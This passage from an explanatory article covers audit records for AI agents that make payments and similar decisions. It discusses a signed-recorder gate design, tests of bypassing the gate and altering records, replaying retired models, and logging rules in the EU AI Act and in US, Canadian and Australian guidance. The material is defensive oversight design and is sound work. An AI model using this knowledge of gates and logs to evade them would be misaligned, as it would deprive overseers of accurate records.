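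None of the conditions concerns calibration, so a company would have to add that evidence itself.

To guard against missing entries, the design also gives only one component the credentials for making lasting changes, and that component must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. The engineer with the bank password could make changes without this acknowledgement, so the company has to make sure nobody else holds such credentials.

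Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a record could pass all the checks even though something had gone wrong. With sound cryptography, an honest recorder and an uncompromised gate key,

chance of a false pass ≤ negligible + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The three ε terms are the chances of a missing event, an undeclared input and a clock error. They depend on how well the company runs its systems, and the researchers don't estimate them. If 1% of actions were missing from the log, for example, stronger signatures would not improve the guarantee.

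The researchers tested a prototype by trying to bypass the gate and alter records, with 10,000 trials of each type of attack. The validator rejected every bad record and accepted every unmodified one. The researchers point out that this confirms only that the mechanism works, since they did not test an attacker with a stolen key.

Their treatment of withdrawn permissions fits replaced models well. If a company revokes a contract at time 5, an action taken under it at time 3 remains valid. But the company can separately revoke the certificate issued for that action, so that later work can't rely on it. Suppose the company withdraws A because of a security flaw. Wednesday's payment was authorized when A made it, but the company might want to suspend a schedule of future payments that A drew up.

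### When nobody can run the old model

An auditor who has the record can repeat the gate's decision at any time, because the gate applies fixed rules to stored evidence. Repeating the model's decision is harder. Rhodes and Kang prove that a replay gives the original result if the software is deterministic and the record includes every input, but hosted language models rarely give exactly the same output twice. The company can't rerun A at all once the provider retires it.

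The record can establish which model acted, whether the company had approved it and whether the gate followed its policy, but not what A would have done in a slightly different case. Suppose a bank's model refused someone a loan, and the applicant suspects that it reacted to their foreign name. The most direct test is to give the same model the same application under different names. Without the model, an investigator can only compare its past decisions on similar applicants, who will also differ in other ways.

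Rerunning the model also has limits. If A pays the same invoice in 97 of 100 attempts, the original payment was typical of A, but the auditor still doesn't know why A made it.

tianpan.co sets a demanding standard: if a company would have to ask the vendor whether the old model is still available, its record falls short. By that standard, almost any company that rents its model would fail. A more realistic aim is to keep the complete record of each decision and prepare for the model's retirement.

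In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An old model could therefore run again one day, but the commitment doesn't give customers a right to run it. A customer that expects disputes could ask its provider to include that right in the contract.

The company can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The company also has to keep the serving software and settings, and it will need suitable chips to run the model again.

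For a closed model, the company could run a final test before the retirement date. It might test A on 1,000 archived payments, and on copies of them with one detail changed, and save the answers. The results would help with later questions, but only those that someone had thought to test for.

### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Paying a supplier's invoice isn't on the Annex III list, so the company in the running example probably wouldn't have to comply.

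Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, with a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. It specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, and neither those fields nor the general requirements mention the model version.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to state the system's version and how it relates to previous versions, describe relevant changes over the system's lifecycle, and include dated and signed test reports. This is close to a history of replacements, but it covers versions of the whole system, which might keep the same number when the model inside changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, the provider has to keep documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article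 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the technical documentation among them.

The minimum for logs is much shorter, at six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least that long, and Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires the same of providers. A company that deleted its logs after six months might comply and still be unable to answer a question about a decision made eight months ago. However, the period also has to suit the system's purpose, and financial institutions have to keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. The EU's AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary, for systems it supervises directly.

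Replacing a model could determine whether the Act applies. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article doesn't specify whether a new model snapshot counts as a significant change, so a company that wants to rely on the exemption needs a dated record of each replacement and what it changed.

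In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. It does not require banks to identify the exact model behind every decision, although tianpan.co presents it as doing so. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and the guidance sets no enforceable requirements even for the models it covers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026), one of the two other agencies that issued it, describes the same limits. Each bank has to decide on suitable controls for agents under its own risk management. As of July, a request for information on generative and agentic AI was still planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

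Canada's rules are more specific. *Guideline E-23*, from the financial regulator OSFI, covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. For every model with more than negligible risk, the institution should record the version, the date it went into use, the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses and the known limitations. It should also keep retired models and their documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, which is difficult with a rented model. The guideline doesn't specify how long that period should be.

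OSFI also expects this inventory to stay up to date, but an up-to-date inventory can omit past versions. A bank that treated the switch from A to B as a modification could change the version field and have an accurate inventory with no trace of A. Adding a dated entry for each replacement would avoid this.

Australia's technical standard for AI in government, from the Digital Transformation Agency, requires version control, end-to-end auditability, and the retention of compliance records when an agency shuts a system down. But it only recommends recording version information in audit logs, so an agency could have a careful history of its models without being able to tell which one made a particular decision.

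### Storage and privacy

Storage costs are a weak argument against full records of high-stakes actions. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the events of a typical task take up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression. For 10,000 tasks a day, ten years of records would need about 40 gigabytes:

10,000 × 365 × 10 × 1.1 KB ≈ 40 GB

Storing the documents and tool responses that the agent read could increase this 10 to 100 times, to as much as 4 terabytes. A company that makes ten high-stakes payments a week would need less than 1 gigabyte for ten years, even at the upper end. Creating the record also takes little time, since the whole system added about 2.7 milliseconds per task.

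Privacy is a better reason to leave data out of the record. The inputs to a medication order include parts of the patient's medical record, and someone could steal a second copy. Data protection law may also require a company to delete personal data, and the AI Act allows such a requirement to override the six-month minimum. If the record is a hash chain, deleting an entry would break it.

A common solution is to put only a hash of the sensitive data in the receipt and store the data separately. Krausz's draft allows this for the text of a claim. The company can later delete the text without breaking the chain. Until then, anyone with access to the text can confirm that it matches the receipt.

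But a hash doesn't hide text that is easy to guess. If the text is a standard phrase plus one of a company's 5,000 supplier account numbers, someone could hash all 5,000 versions and see which matches. The draft has this weakness because it hashes only the text of the claim. The company could prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing, storing the value with the text, and deleting both together.

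After the input text is deleted, an auditor can still learn which model acted, under which rules and with what results, but can't check whether the invoice justified the payment. A company could therefore keep the main fields for as long as anyone can dispute a decision, and delete the inputs sooner unless a dispute has begun. A hospital must already keep its patients' records, so its gate could store a reference and a hash instead of a second copy. The hospital would then need to preserve the record as it stood when the agent prepared the order, because a record with an updated medication list would no longer match the stored hash.
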